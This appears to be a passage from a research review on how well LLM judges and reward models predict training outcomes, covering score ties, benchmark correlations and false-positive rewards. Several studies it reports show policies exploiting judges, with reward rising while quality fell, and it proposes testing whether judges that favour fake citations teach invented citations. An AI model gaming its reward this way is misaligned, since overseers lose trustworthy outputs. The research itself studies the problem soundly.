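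The other reason is ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

Ties also make small biases matter more. If several answers share the top score, a cue that adds a single point to one of them determines which one is selected. The MAWILE audit would have missed such a bias because it counted a one-point shift as no change.

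Comparing answers directly can recover some of the lost information. GPT-5 rated the two answers equal in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored them separately and in 3.9% when it compared them. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both figures include 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which are easy to judge. In a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the extra calls, comparison did worse than scoring.

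Overall correlation was still useful for ranking judges. On 500 prompts scored by five judges, ranking by correlation gave the same order as ranking by recovery, from GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.87, recovery 69.4%) to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 18.6%). Correlation is less useful for deciding whether one judge is good enough, partly because it depends on the answers being compared. Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other answers apart.

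### Do benchmark scores predict results after training?

Most benchmarks for reward models report accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that its benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results well, but that the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best for training. Policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage. One possible cause, raised in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training a reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark.

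In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. They then checked the judges' written reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

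They also correlated benchmark scores with the average performance of the trained policies. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter score that requires both the verdict and the reason to be right.

This comparison covers only about seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects the result. Without it, correlations calculated from the published averages are about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to most of these judges, but not to RRM-32B, which failed badly. The researchers had also trained two of the judges to do well on the stricter score, so the result needs testing on other teams' judges.

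### A near-null result

False positives do not always cause measurable damage. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using automatic tests instead of an LLM judge. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. The other half used about a hundred additional tests per task. After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the rewards by 8.4 points, but performance on new tasks was 0.2 points lower than with the stronger tests. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

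A small check before training predicted where false rewards would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each task's false rewards during training. However, the false-positive rate did not grow as training went on, which suggests that the model was not learning to exploit the tests. The errors were specific to individual tasks, which may explain why they did so little damage. By contrast, an empty reply that an LLM judge wrongly accepts can earn a reward on many tasks.

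In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a modest error rate also did not prevent learning. Qwen2.5-7B acted as both policy and judge on calculus problems, and it improved even though the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%. On number puzzles, the researchers tried four prompts for the same judge. The policy learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, but not the most explicit one. An average error rate measured under one prompt may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens in training under another.

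### What remains untested

The best causal evidence concerns propensity, because Lyu and colleagues changed it directly. Exploitation occurred in all three seeded runs that matched the unseeded controls, and in none of the controls. The trend across doses narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The four runs that blocked a pattern are also experiments, because blocking sets the pattern's false-positive rate to zero, but four runs are very few. Zhang's comparison of tests is causal too, but only for small models and short training. The links between training results and a judge's AUROC, accuracy or quality of reasoning are only correlations across a handful of judges that differ in many other ways.

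None of these training studies used a flip rate, an excess flip rate or strict robustness as a predictor. For example, none tested whether training against a judge that favours fake citations leads a policy to invent citations. A direct test would train copies of one policy against several judges that are about equally accurate but respond differently to a citation, and count the citations in the policy's answers as training proceeds. The results on exposure suggest first measuring how often the starting policy cites sources and how much reward a citation adds.
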